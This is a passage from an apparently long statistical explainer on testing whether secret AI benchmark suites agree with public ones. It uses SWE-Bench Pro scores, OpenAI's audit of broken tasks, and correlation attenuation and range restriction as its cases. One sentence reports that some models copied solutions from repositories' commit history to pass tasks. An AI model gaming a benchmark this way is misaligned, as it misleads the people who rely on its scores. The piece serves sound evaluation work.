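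The log-odds scale removes this distortion if moving to a harder suite divides every model's odds by the same factor. Real suites may not behave this way, partly because their tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose we add to the medium suite an equal number of tasks that both models always solve. A now scores 75% and B 65%, and the gap in log-odds falls from 0.81 to 0.46, although neither model has changed. Methods that estimate each task's difficulty separately can handle this, but they need per-task results.

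Switching to log-odds doesn't make the comparison more precise either. The standard error of a score's log-odds is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)). In the example with 40 secret tasks, the minimum detectable difference without pairing is 1.3 in log-odds, which means A's odds relative to B's would have to be 3.7 times as high on one suite as on the other. Log-odds are also infinite for scores of 0% and 100%, so analysts usually add half a success and half a failure before calculating them.

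The choice of scale can create a disagreement as well as remove one. In the first invented example, models A and D are 26 points apart on both suites, so the difference in gaps is zero. In log-odds, their gap is 1.23 on the public benchmark and 1.07 on the secret suite. Evaluators should report results on both scales and be wary of any disagreement that appears on only one.

### Testing many models

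Ten models form 45 pairs. Even if the two suites agree perfectly about all of them, testing each pair at the 5% level will flag about two on average. Testing only the most striking pair has the same problem, because choosing it required looking at all 45.

Two corrections are common. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. *evalci* applies either correction to every pair of models, including those the user might have left out of the report.

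The corrections make small differences even harder to detect. With 45 pairs, the most extreme result must be at least 3.26 standard errors from zero to pass Holm's first threshold. With 40 secret tasks, any one pair needs a true difference of at least 47 points to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the tasks are unpaired, or 33 points if they are paired.

An evaluator who suspects one developer of training on public tasks can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by naming that developer's model in advance. The evaluator then compares the change in that model's score between the suites with the average change of the other nine models. This requires only one test, and the average of nine models is less noisy than the change in a single model's score. The minimum detectable difference is then about 24 points without pairing and 17 with it.

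### When a test can show agreement

If the true difference is 10 points, a test with 40 secret tasks will miss it 86% of the time without pairing and 77% of the time with pairing. "No significant difference" is therefore the likely result whether the suites agree or differ by 10 points. Smaller suites make a difference even harder to detect, so an owner who wanted to report agreement would have a reason to use fewer tasks.

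Overlapping confidence intervals are even weaker evidence that two models are equal. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard ranks Muse Spark 1.1 (61.5%) and GPT-5.4 (59.1%) joint first because their intervals overlap. With 731 tasks and scores near 60%, intervals overlap until the models are about 7 points apart, but a 5-point gap would be significant even in an unpaired test.

To show agreement, an evaluator has to start from the hypothesis that the suites disagree by at least some margin, such as 10 points, and reject it. This equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of +10 or more and one against −10 or less. Both hypotheses are rejected exactly when the 90% interval for D lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

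With 40 unpaired secret tasks, the 90% interval is ±1.645 × 11.5, or ±19 points. This design cannot show agreement within 10 points, because the interval would not fit between −10 and +10 even if the observed D were exactly zero. Pairing narrows the interval to ±13 points, which is still too wide. With 200 secret tasks and pairing, the interval is ±7 points, and the test shows agreement if the observed D is within about 3 points of zero. For an 80% chance of showing agreement when the true difference is zero, the evaluator needs about 330 secret tasks with pairing or about 1,500 without it.

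Before seeing the results, the evaluator should set the margin to the smallest difference that would change a decision. Otherwise, the owner of a 40-task suite could choose a margin of 20 points and report agreement, even though a 20-point disagreement could reorder closely matched models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its margins in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it detects is a false alarm. An agreement test could include a similar check by running one model twice and treating the results as if they came from two models.

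### SWE-Bench Pro, with public and private tasks built alike

Most secret suites differ from public benchmarks in many ways besides secrecy. SWE-Bench Pro offers a cleaner comparison because Scale AI built all its tasks the same way. The company took pairs of consecutive commits from code repositories, had engineers build a working environment for each task, and had people write the instructions and check the tests. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source repositories, and the 276 commercial tasks come from 18 startup codebases.

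The 858 held-out tasks would be better still, since they mirror the public set but come from 12 other open-source repositories. If the models scored near 50% on both sets, the minimum detectable difference would be about 10 points without pairing and 7 with pairing. Scale AI has not published scores for the held-out set, so only the commercial set allows a comparison.

The table shows the six model configurations for which Scale AI's 2025 paper reports comparable scores on both sets. The 95% margins of error for the drop are calculated from the two scores, with every task treated as independent.

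| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

The public runs were limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. The commercial runs had the same step limit, but Scale AI does not state whether the cost limit applied. With no cost limit and up to 250 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks. The software vendor Morph, in a table compiled from Scale AI's leaderboards, compares this score with the 9.1% on commercial tasks. However, 25 points of the apparent 34-point drop are the difference between the model's scores on the same public tasks under the looser and tighter limits.

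Three of the six drops are statistically significant, even after Holm's correction. But tasks from the same repository are not independent. Scale AI reports that in some public repositories no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved over half. A correlation of just 0.1 between outcomes from the same repository would widen the margin for GPT-5 (high) from 5.3 points to about 11, and none of the drops would then be significant.

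A real drop may also just mean that startup code is harder. In its paper, Scale AI attributes the lower scores to the difficulty of enterprise codebases, but on its leaderboard page it presents them as a more realistic measure of generalization. Comparing the gaps of two models avoids this question. The largest difference among the 15 pairs of models is 8.9 points, between GPT-5 (high) and GPT-4o. Its p-value of 0.0035 narrowly misses Holm's first threshold of 0.0033, and on the log-odds scale the difference is less than one standard error from zero. GPT-4o scored only 4.9% on the public set, so its score could not have fallen by 10 points.

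Newer models are a better test because they score near 50%, where the choice of scale hardly matters. Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale AI's private leaderboard includes four models that ran on both sets with the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 6.8 |
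| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set but trails it by 3.7 on the commercial set, so the gap between them shifts by 10.9 points. Without pairing the models' results by task, the standard error of that shift is 5.0 points and the p-value is 0.03, which is not significant after Holm's correction for six model pairs. If the models' outcomes correlate at 0.5 on both sets, the standard error falls to 3.5 points and the p-value to 0.002, which is significant after the correction. Determining whether this shift counts as a disagreement therefore requires per-task results as well as the published scores.

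The two Muse Spark models are a rare case in which the data support a claim of agreement. Their gap is 6.5 points on the public set and 6.8 on the commercial one. Even without pairing, the 90% interval for the difference between these gaps runs from −8 to +8 points, so the result passes an equivalence test with a 10-point margin but would fail with a 5-point margin.

### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

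OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). A parallel review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

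Some broken tasks fail correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Other broken tasks have tests so shallow that incomplete solutions pass. According to OpenAI, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Shallow tests, good guesses at unstated requirements, or memorized solutions could explain this.

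Flaws like these can produce a difference in gaps unrelated to secrecy. If two models get the same result on every broken task, a true 10-point gap between them shrinks to 7 on the public set. If the commercial tasks were all sound, D would be 3 points, and adding more tasks of the same quality would not remove it. The commercial set came from the same process, so it probably has flaws too, but OpenAI's audit did not cover it. Cheating can have a similar effect. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because, as The Decoder reports, some models had copied solutions from the repositories' commit history. If a model could do this only on the public tasks, its score would fall further on the commercial ones.

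The public scores can't be recalculated without the broken tasks because, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard, and companies' internal benchmarks too, to publish audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Morph reports that Scale AI released a validated public set of 642 tasks in September 2026. That is 12% fewer than the original 731, a much smaller cut than OpenAI's estimate suggests, though Scale AI may have repaired some tasks instead of removing them. Models would have to be run on the new set before it could be compared with the commercial one.

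## How noise and a small number of models distort correlations

Each SWE-Bench Pro comparison involved two models. An evaluator with ten models may prefer a single correlation, which uses every score and avoids 45 separate pairwise tests. But chance error in the scores lowers a correlation, so two suites that measure the same ability will still appear to disagree somewhat. With few models, the correlation can also be far above or below its expected value.

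### Why noise lowers a correlation

Noise in two sets of scores lowers the correlation between them, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The argument goes back to Spearman's *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). A model's observed score is x = X + e on the secret suite and y = Y + f on the public benchmark, where X and Y are the model's true success rates and e and f are chance errors. The errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the true rates.

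A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by both standard deviations, and the covariance is the average product of the scores' distances from their means. Because the errors are unrelated to everything else, they add nothing to the covariance on average:

cov(x, y) = cov(X, Y).

They do add to the spread of the scores, since var(x) = var(X) + var(e). The share of the spread that reflects real differences between models is the reliability of the score:

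R_x = var(X)/(var(X) + var(e)).

R_y is the same quantity for the public benchmark. The standard deviation of x is that of X divided by √R_x, so substituting into the definition of a correlation gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_x × R_y).

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same reduction in correlation from independent errors and warns that more observations do not remove it. In an agreement test the observations are models, so testing more of them makes the estimated correlation more precise, but the estimate still converges on the lowered value.

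*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on using language models in psychology, gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40. Its expected correlation with even a perfectly reliable measure of the same trait is only √0.40, or about 0.63. Well-established tests for humans usually have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90.

Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves. Published correlations between AI benchmarks have this weakness. Two evaluators could compare the same models on the same kinds of task and report different correlations only because one used a smaller suite.

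### Two suites that agree perfectly

Suppose a set of models has true success rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on each suite, and the true correlation between the suites is 1. The secret suite has 40 tasks and an average score of 60%. The public benchmark has 500 tasks and an average score of 70%.

The error variance of a secret score is 0.6 × 0.4/40 = 0.006, or 60 squared percentage points, and that of a public score is 4.2. The variance of the true rates is 10², or 100. The reliabilities are 100/160 = 0.625 for the secret suite and 100/104.2 = 0.96 for the public benchmark. The expected correlation is √(0.625 × 0.96), or 0.77.

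Perfect agreement between the suites would produce a correlation of 0.77, so observing 0.77 is no sign of disagreement. An evaluator who compared it with 1 would conclude, without evidence, that the suites measure partly different things. The table gives the expected correlation for other sizes of secret suite.

| Secret tasks | Reliability | Expected correlation, separate errors | Expected correlation, half of the error shared |
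|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The last column accounts for all the models running the same tasks, which means that part of the chance error moves every score together and does not affect the correlation. When any two models' outcomes correlate at 0.5 across tasks, as in the paired examples above, all the models share half of the error variance. Only the other half lowers the correlation, so the expected correlation for 40 tasks is 0.87. An outsider without per-task results cannot tell which column applies.

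Repeated runs help here for the same reason they help in a paired comparison. If half the error is shared and 65% of each model's variance lies between tasks, running each of the 40 tasks five times raises the expected correlation from 0.87 to 0.93, nearly as much as enlarging the suite to 100 tasks would.

Noise also lowers rank correlations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.77 corresponds to about 0.76 for Spearman's coefficient and only 0.56 for Kendall's. A 40-task suite that would rank the models perfectly without noise would therefore produce a Kendall's coefficient of 0.56 on average, which looks like weak agreement.

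The choice of reference answers is a source of noise that is easy to miss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks with several valid answers where the scorer accepts only one of them, chosen at random. It proves that the scores from two runs of such a benchmark correlate at less than 1 across models. The standard error calculated from the number of tasks covers this noise only if the reference answers vary independently from task to task.

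Errors can also raise a correlation if they are related across the two suites. If both suites contain bugs from the same code repositories, a model that handles those repositories unusually well scores higher on both. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found a similar effect in image classification. The errors in two scores for how difficult an image is to learn, both computed from the same training run, correlated at 0.28. In their simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15.

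### Correcting for attenuation

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R_x × R_y).

With the reliabilities in the example, correcting for noise raises an observed correlation of 0.70 to 0.90, which suggests that noise explains most of the apparent disagreement. An observed 0.85 becomes 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. If two suites agree perfectly, the corrected correlation will exceed 1 about half the time, because the observed correlation will be above its expected value that often.

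Across the six SWE-Bench Pro configurations in Scale AI's paper, public and commercial scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.93. If the errors are independent, subtracting the average error variance from the observed variance gives reliabilities of about 0.97 for the public set and 0.87 for the commercial set. Correcting the correlation for these reliabilities gives 1.02.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, recommends reporting such values as 1.0. He also summarizes cautions from earlier work that a corrected correlation is not comparable with an uncorrected one, is unsuited to hypothesis tests and does not replace precise measurement. But the correction helps distinguish a correlation that is low because of measurement error from one that is low because the two things are unrelated.

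An unstable correction also produces values that are wrong but possible, so cutting impossible values back to 1 does not solve the problem. Li and Ni simulated 50 units, each measured three times, with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2. The corrected correlation, cut back to the range from −1 to 1, had an average squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected one. Those reliabilities are much lower than the 0.62 in the example, and the correction works well when reliability is high and well estimated.

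The correction can fail because it divides by an estimate that can be close to zero. Li and Ni correlated the two difficulty scores within each of the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100, using about 500 images per class. The corrected value exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the correction's expected squared error is infinite under fairly general conditions, even if the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate training runs.

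Evaluators can calculate the error variance from the number of tasks, but they must estimate the true spread from the few models tested. In the example with 40 tasks, the error variance is 60 and the observed variance of the secret scores is 160 on average. If the scores are normally distributed, the observed variance across five models will fall below 60 about 17% of the time, making the estimated reliability negative and the correction undefined. With ten models, this happens about 5% of the time.

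Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. With 500 units and reliabilities of 0.2, their rule reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 units, it made no correction in 94% of runs. Comparisons of agent suites seldom include even 20 models, so the rule would often leave the correlation uncorrected unless the suites were much more reliable.

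The correction also makes the confidence interval 29% wider, because both ends are divided by 0.77. This calculation treats the reliabilities as known. In Li and Ni's simulations at a reliability of 0.2, an interval that allowed for uncertainty in the reliabilities had an average width of about 1.9, almost the entire range from −1 to 1. With few models, it is therefore safer to report the uncorrected correlation next to the value expected under perfect agreement.

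### How far a correlation from a few models can stray

The usual interval for a Pearson correlation uses a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. The chance variation in a correlation r is lopsided near 1, because r cannot go any higher. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the variation becomes roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3),

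where n is the number of models. The evaluator takes 1.96 standard errors to either side of z and converts both ends back to correlations. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With ten models the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which converts to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95.

| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
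| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

With five models, a correlation of 0.8 does not rule out that the suites tend to order models in opposite ways. The formula for the confidence interval does not include the number of tasks, so a suite with 10,000 tasks would give the same interval if it yielded the same correlation for the same number of models.

Attenuation makes these intervals harder to interpret because they describe the correlation between noisy scores. If an evaluator with ten models and the 40-task suite observes a correlation of 0.6, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89. It contains both zero, the value for unrelated suites, and 0.77, the value for suites that agree perfectly, so the evaluator cannot rule out either possibility. If the suites agree perfectly, 95% of such comparisons would give a correlation between about 0.28 and 0.94.

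In the contest with industrial scenarios, execution scores on 11 public and 11 hidden scenarios had a correlation of −0.13. If each scenario were simply passed or failed, scores were near 50%, and true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reliability of each set of scores would be about 0.31. Even if the teams' true success rates on the two sets agreed perfectly, the expected correlation would then be only 0.31, and 95% of results from 13 teams would lie between about −0.3 and 0.7, a range that includes the observed −0.13. The actual spread between the teams may have been larger, which would make perfect agreement less plausible, but the correlation alone is not enough to determine whether the two sets disagree.

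Fisher's method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the pairs of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each score has a bell-shaped distribution and the two are linearly related. A handful of models is too few to check this, and a single weak or strong model can dominate the result. In the first example, the scores of the four invented models have a correlation of 0.94, with an interval from −0.24 to almost 1. Without the weakest model, D, the correlation falls to 0.70, partly because the other three models' scores are closer together.

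The other assumption is that the models are independent draws from a population. Evaluators choose models because they are popular, new or available, so the population is hard to define. Independence also fails when several models come from one developer.

### Counting the possible orders

Rank correlations allow a test without the normal distribution. Suppose that the secret suite has nothing to do with the public benchmark. Five models can finish on the secret suite in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and each is equally likely. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient for n models is

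1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For five models this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20.

The coefficient is 1 only if the orders match exactly. Swapping two neighbours changes two ranks by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the coefficient is 0.9. There are four ways to do this. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives 0.8, and there are three ways to do that.

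| Spearman's coefficient | Orders out of 120 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 or more | 5 | 4.2% |
| 0.8 or more | 8 | 6.7% |
| 0.7 or more | 14 | 11.7% |

A coefficient of 0.8 from five models is not significant at the 5% level. A coefficient of 0.9 is significant only if the evaluator decided in advance to test for positive agreement alone. In a two-sided test, which also counts strong negative correlations, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant. The four invented models had a coefficient of 0.80, and 4 of the 24 possible orders of four models give a coefficient at least that high.

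Noise can also easily make suites that agree appear to disagree, because it often swaps neighbouring models in the ranking. Two models whose true success rates differ by 5 points will finish in the wrong order on a 40-task suite roughly 30% of the time, or about 20% if their outcomes correlate at 0.5. Five models with gaps of that size form four neighbouring pairs, so the rankings are unlikely to match exactly even when the suites agree perfectly.

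Published tables of benchmark correlations often depend on samples this small. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database, including pairs with as few as five models in common. The median correlation is 0.73. A median over many pairs is steadier than any one entry. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or higher in 14 of the 120 possible orderings. Epoch AI cautions that the correlations depend on few observations and on which models someone chose to test.

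### Why related models count for less

A developer's models often share training data, methods and a base model. Suppose an evaluator tests five models from each of two developers. The first developer's models average 70% on both suites, and the second's average 50%. Within each developer, the models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the differences on one suite are unrelated to those on the other.

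The correlation across all ten models is 0.8. The gap between the developers contributes 100 to both the variance and the covariance, while differences among each developer's models add 25 to the variance alone (100/125 = 0.8). Fisher's method for ten models would give an interval from 0.34 to 0.95. But the only result the suites share is that one developer's models are better than the other's, so the correlation reflects a single comparison.

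In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

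They then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared base architecture added another 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Similarity among all models does little harm in an agreement test because shifts common to every model cancel out, but similarity within one developer's models shifts them relative to the others. Kim and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, so their percentages do not carry over to agent tasks, where a failed attempt is not limited to a fixed set of wrong answers. Their results still show that it is unrealistic to treat each model as an independent observation.

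In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that favour one model family over others of equal ability. They analysed five public benchmarks and five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. To check that the patterns were not noise, they split the models into two halves by owner and found similar family effects in both.

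They also rescored the models using only the half of the questions with the smallest family effects. On four of the benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. Rescoring on random halves reversed 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the family effects made no detectable difference. No family consistently gained across benchmarks, so an evaluator could not predict which family would gain on a particular secret suite.

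There is some evidence that one developer's models share a distinct pattern of scores on agent suites. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* splits a table of benchmark scores into statistical components. The largest, which accounts for about half of the variance, reflects general capability. The second gives its highest weights to agent benchmarks and negative weights to some vision and mathematics benchmarks. The five models that score highest on this second component are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant, and the analysis filled in many missing scores. If the pattern is real, a comparison between a secret agent suite and a public mathematics benchmark would shift all the Claude models in the same direction, and what looked like five separate disagreements would have one cause.

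A rough formula shows how much information related models provide. Let there be N models, m from each developer. Let c_S measure how strongly the scores of one developer's models correlate on the secret suite, and c_P the same on the public benchmark. If the suites are otherwise unrelated, the variance of the observed correlation grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × c_S × c_P, so the effective number of models is about

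N/(1 + (m − 1) × c_S × c_P).

If twelve models come from four developers, and scores of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.7 on each suite, the effective number of independent models is 12/1.98, or about six. For an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is 0.42 to 0.94 with twelve independent models and −0.03 to 0.98 with six.

Evaluators rarely know these correlations, so they have to use judgement. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of tests of how well models judge their own answers, used eight models, including three from Google and two from Anthropic. The paper counts the eight models as about five independent training lineages. Using a sample size of five instead of eight widens Fisher's interval for a correlation of 0.8 from 0.22–0.96 to one that includes zero.

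Different settings of the same model are an even clearer case. Scale AI's six SWE-Bench Pro configurations include GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. With all six, the correlation is 0.93 and its interval runs from 0.51 to 0.99. Without GPT-5's medium setting, the correlation is still 0.93, but the interval starts at 0.25.

Company names don't always show which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) offers a way to look for such links, using biologists' methods to build family trees from the similarity of models' outputs. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees largely matched the known relationships. An evaluator could use such a tree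 to choose one model from each branch, or drop one branch at a time to see whether the correlation depends on it.

Neither approach creates more independent models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises that with fewer than about five independent models, every statistical method for grouped data becomes highly unreliable. Researchers should then describe the models they tested and not generalize to others. Few companies build frontier models, so many comparisons between secret suites and public benchmarks are close to that limit, even if they include many models from each company.

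## Why agreement looks weaker among closely matched frontier models

Correlations between benchmarks usually cover models of very different strength, but most readers of a secret suite's results care about the strongest few. Two suites can rank a wide range of models almost identically and still disagree on the order of the best five. Correlation falls when the models in a group differ little from one another, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

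### What a narrower range does to a correlation

Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line that predicts secret scores from public ones for a wide range of models. The public scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each extra point on the public benchmark predicts one extra point on the secret suite, and the secret scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The variance of the secret scores is 20² + 9.7², or about 494. The line accounts for 400 of that, or 81%, and the correlation is the square root of this share, 0.90.

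The evaluator now keeps only the frontier models, whose public scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The line and the scatter around it are unchanged, but the variance in secret-suite scores is now 119, of which the line explains only 25, or 21%. The correlation falls to 0.46, although the suites disagree no more about any single model than before.

For the general formula, let r be the correlation in the full group and u the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one. In the full group the line explains a share r² of the variance and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Narrowing the range multiplies the explained part by u² and leaves the other part alone, so the new correlation is

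r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

| Correlation in the full group | Three quarters of the spread | Half of the spread | A quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Frontier models can be closer together than any column in the table covers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares the scores of 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models' developers reported most of these scores. The correlation across all 34 models was 0.72. The five best coding models spanned only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

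On Amin's regression line, a 1.3-point lead in coding predicts a 0.7-point lead in science, but science scores typically fall 8.2 points from the line. The five models' coding scores have less than a twentieth of the full group's spread, so the formula predicts a correlation below 0.05 among them. Coding and science scores could look unrelated among the top models even if the relationship between the two abilities is unchanged.

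### Noise counts for more at the frontier

Part of the scatter around the line is chance error, which does not shrink when the models are closer together. In the previous section's example, a secret suite of 40 tasks and a public benchmark of 500 agree perfectly. The table shows the same calculation for wider and narrower spreads of true success rates, with the error variances unchanged.

| Standard deviation of true rates (points) | Reliability, secret | Reliability, public | Expected correlation | With half of the error shared |
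|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The same two suites would show a correlation of about 0.93 across a wide range of models but 0.50 among frontier models. A Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.33, so the suites would rank two frontier models in the same order about two times out of three. Enlarging the secret suite to 500 tasks would raise the expected correlation among frontier models to 0.85.

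*Benchmark^2* (2026) compares benchmarks within several fields. Two of its mathematics benchmarks have a Kendall's coefficient of 0.99, but AIME 2024, a small set of problems from a school competition, reaches only 0.62 to 0.71 with the others. The paper attributes this to the competition's unusual difficulty. Noise could also explain it, because a benchmark with few problems would correlate less with the others even if it were no harder.

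An evaluator who corrects for both restricted range and noise can easily remove the same error twice. The range formula also works in reverse, with u as the wide standard deviation divided by the narrow one. An observed correlation of 0.50 at the frontier becomes 0.92 for a group with four times the spread. This is close to the 0.93 in the table because scores are more reliable in a wider group, and the range correction already includes most of that gain. Dividing 0.92 by 0.50, the correction factor for noise at the frontier, would give an impossible correlation of 1.8.

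The noise correction must use reliabilities from the same group as the correlation. Dividing the correlation of 0.92 by the wide group's reliability of 0.93 gives 0.99, close to the 1.0 expected for two suites that agree perfectly. Correcting for noise at the frontier first gives 1.0, which the range formula leaves unchanged.

### The SAT as the classic case

Test designers have dealt with range restriction for decades because colleges admit students partly on their test scores. The best-known example is the SAT, which Truong and colleagues recommend as a model for secret AI benchmarks. A college can compare SAT scores with grades only for students who enrolled, and most applicants with low scores did not.

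In the College Board study *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019) examined 223,858 students at 171 colleges. They calculated the correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades at each college and averaged the results, giving more weight to colleges with more students. The average correlation was 0.32 before correction for range restriction and 0.51 after. The same correction raised the correlation between the SAT's reading and writing section and its mathematics section from 0.58 to 0.78.

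The correction is large enough to change how people describe the test. Westrick and colleagues cite a convention under which a correlation from 0.30 up to 0.50 is medium and one of 0.50 or more is large, so the correction moves the SAT from medium to large. The corrected figure estimates what the correlation would be if the students had the same range of scores as everyone who took the test, including people whose college grades nobody has observed.

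The simple formula gives a smaller correction, raising 0.32 only to 0.37. This uses a standard deviation in total scores of 163 points for the enrolled students and 195 for the 1.7 million graduating seniors who took the test. The actual correction is larger, probably because students at one college resemble one another more than students across all 171 do. It also uses a method that the statistician Lawley published in 1943, which can account for selection on several measures at once, such as test scores and high school grades.

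A later College Board study, *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024), followed students who entered college in 2018. Scores varied less at the more selective public colleges, with a standard deviation of 130 points, than at the less selective ones, where it was 160. Despite the narrower range, the corrected correlation with first-year grades was higher at the more selective public colleges (0.55) than at the less selective ones (0.50). Across all colleges, the corrected correlation was 0.53 in the first year and 0.52 in the fourth.

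The raw and corrected correlations suit different decisions. An admissions office that wants to know how well the SAT predicts grades across all applicants needs something closer to the corrected value. A dean who uses SAT scores to decide which enrolled students need extra support should use the raw one. The College Board publishes both, and owners of secret suites could do the same.

### Why the correction is risky for AI models

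The correction assumes that one straight line fits the whole range. Score gaps between models shrink near 0% and 100%, so the relationship between scores on an easy test and a hard one is usually curved. Epoch AI uses rank correlations to compare benchmarks because it expects such curves. A rank correlation does not require a straight line, but it also falls when the range narrows, and the correction formula for Pearson's coefficient is only approximate when applied to it.

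The formula also assumes that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. On a hard agent suite, weak models all score near zero, so their scores scatter less than those of models in the middle of the scale. A group that includes many weak models will then show a high correlation, and the correlation among frontier models will be lower than the formula predicts.

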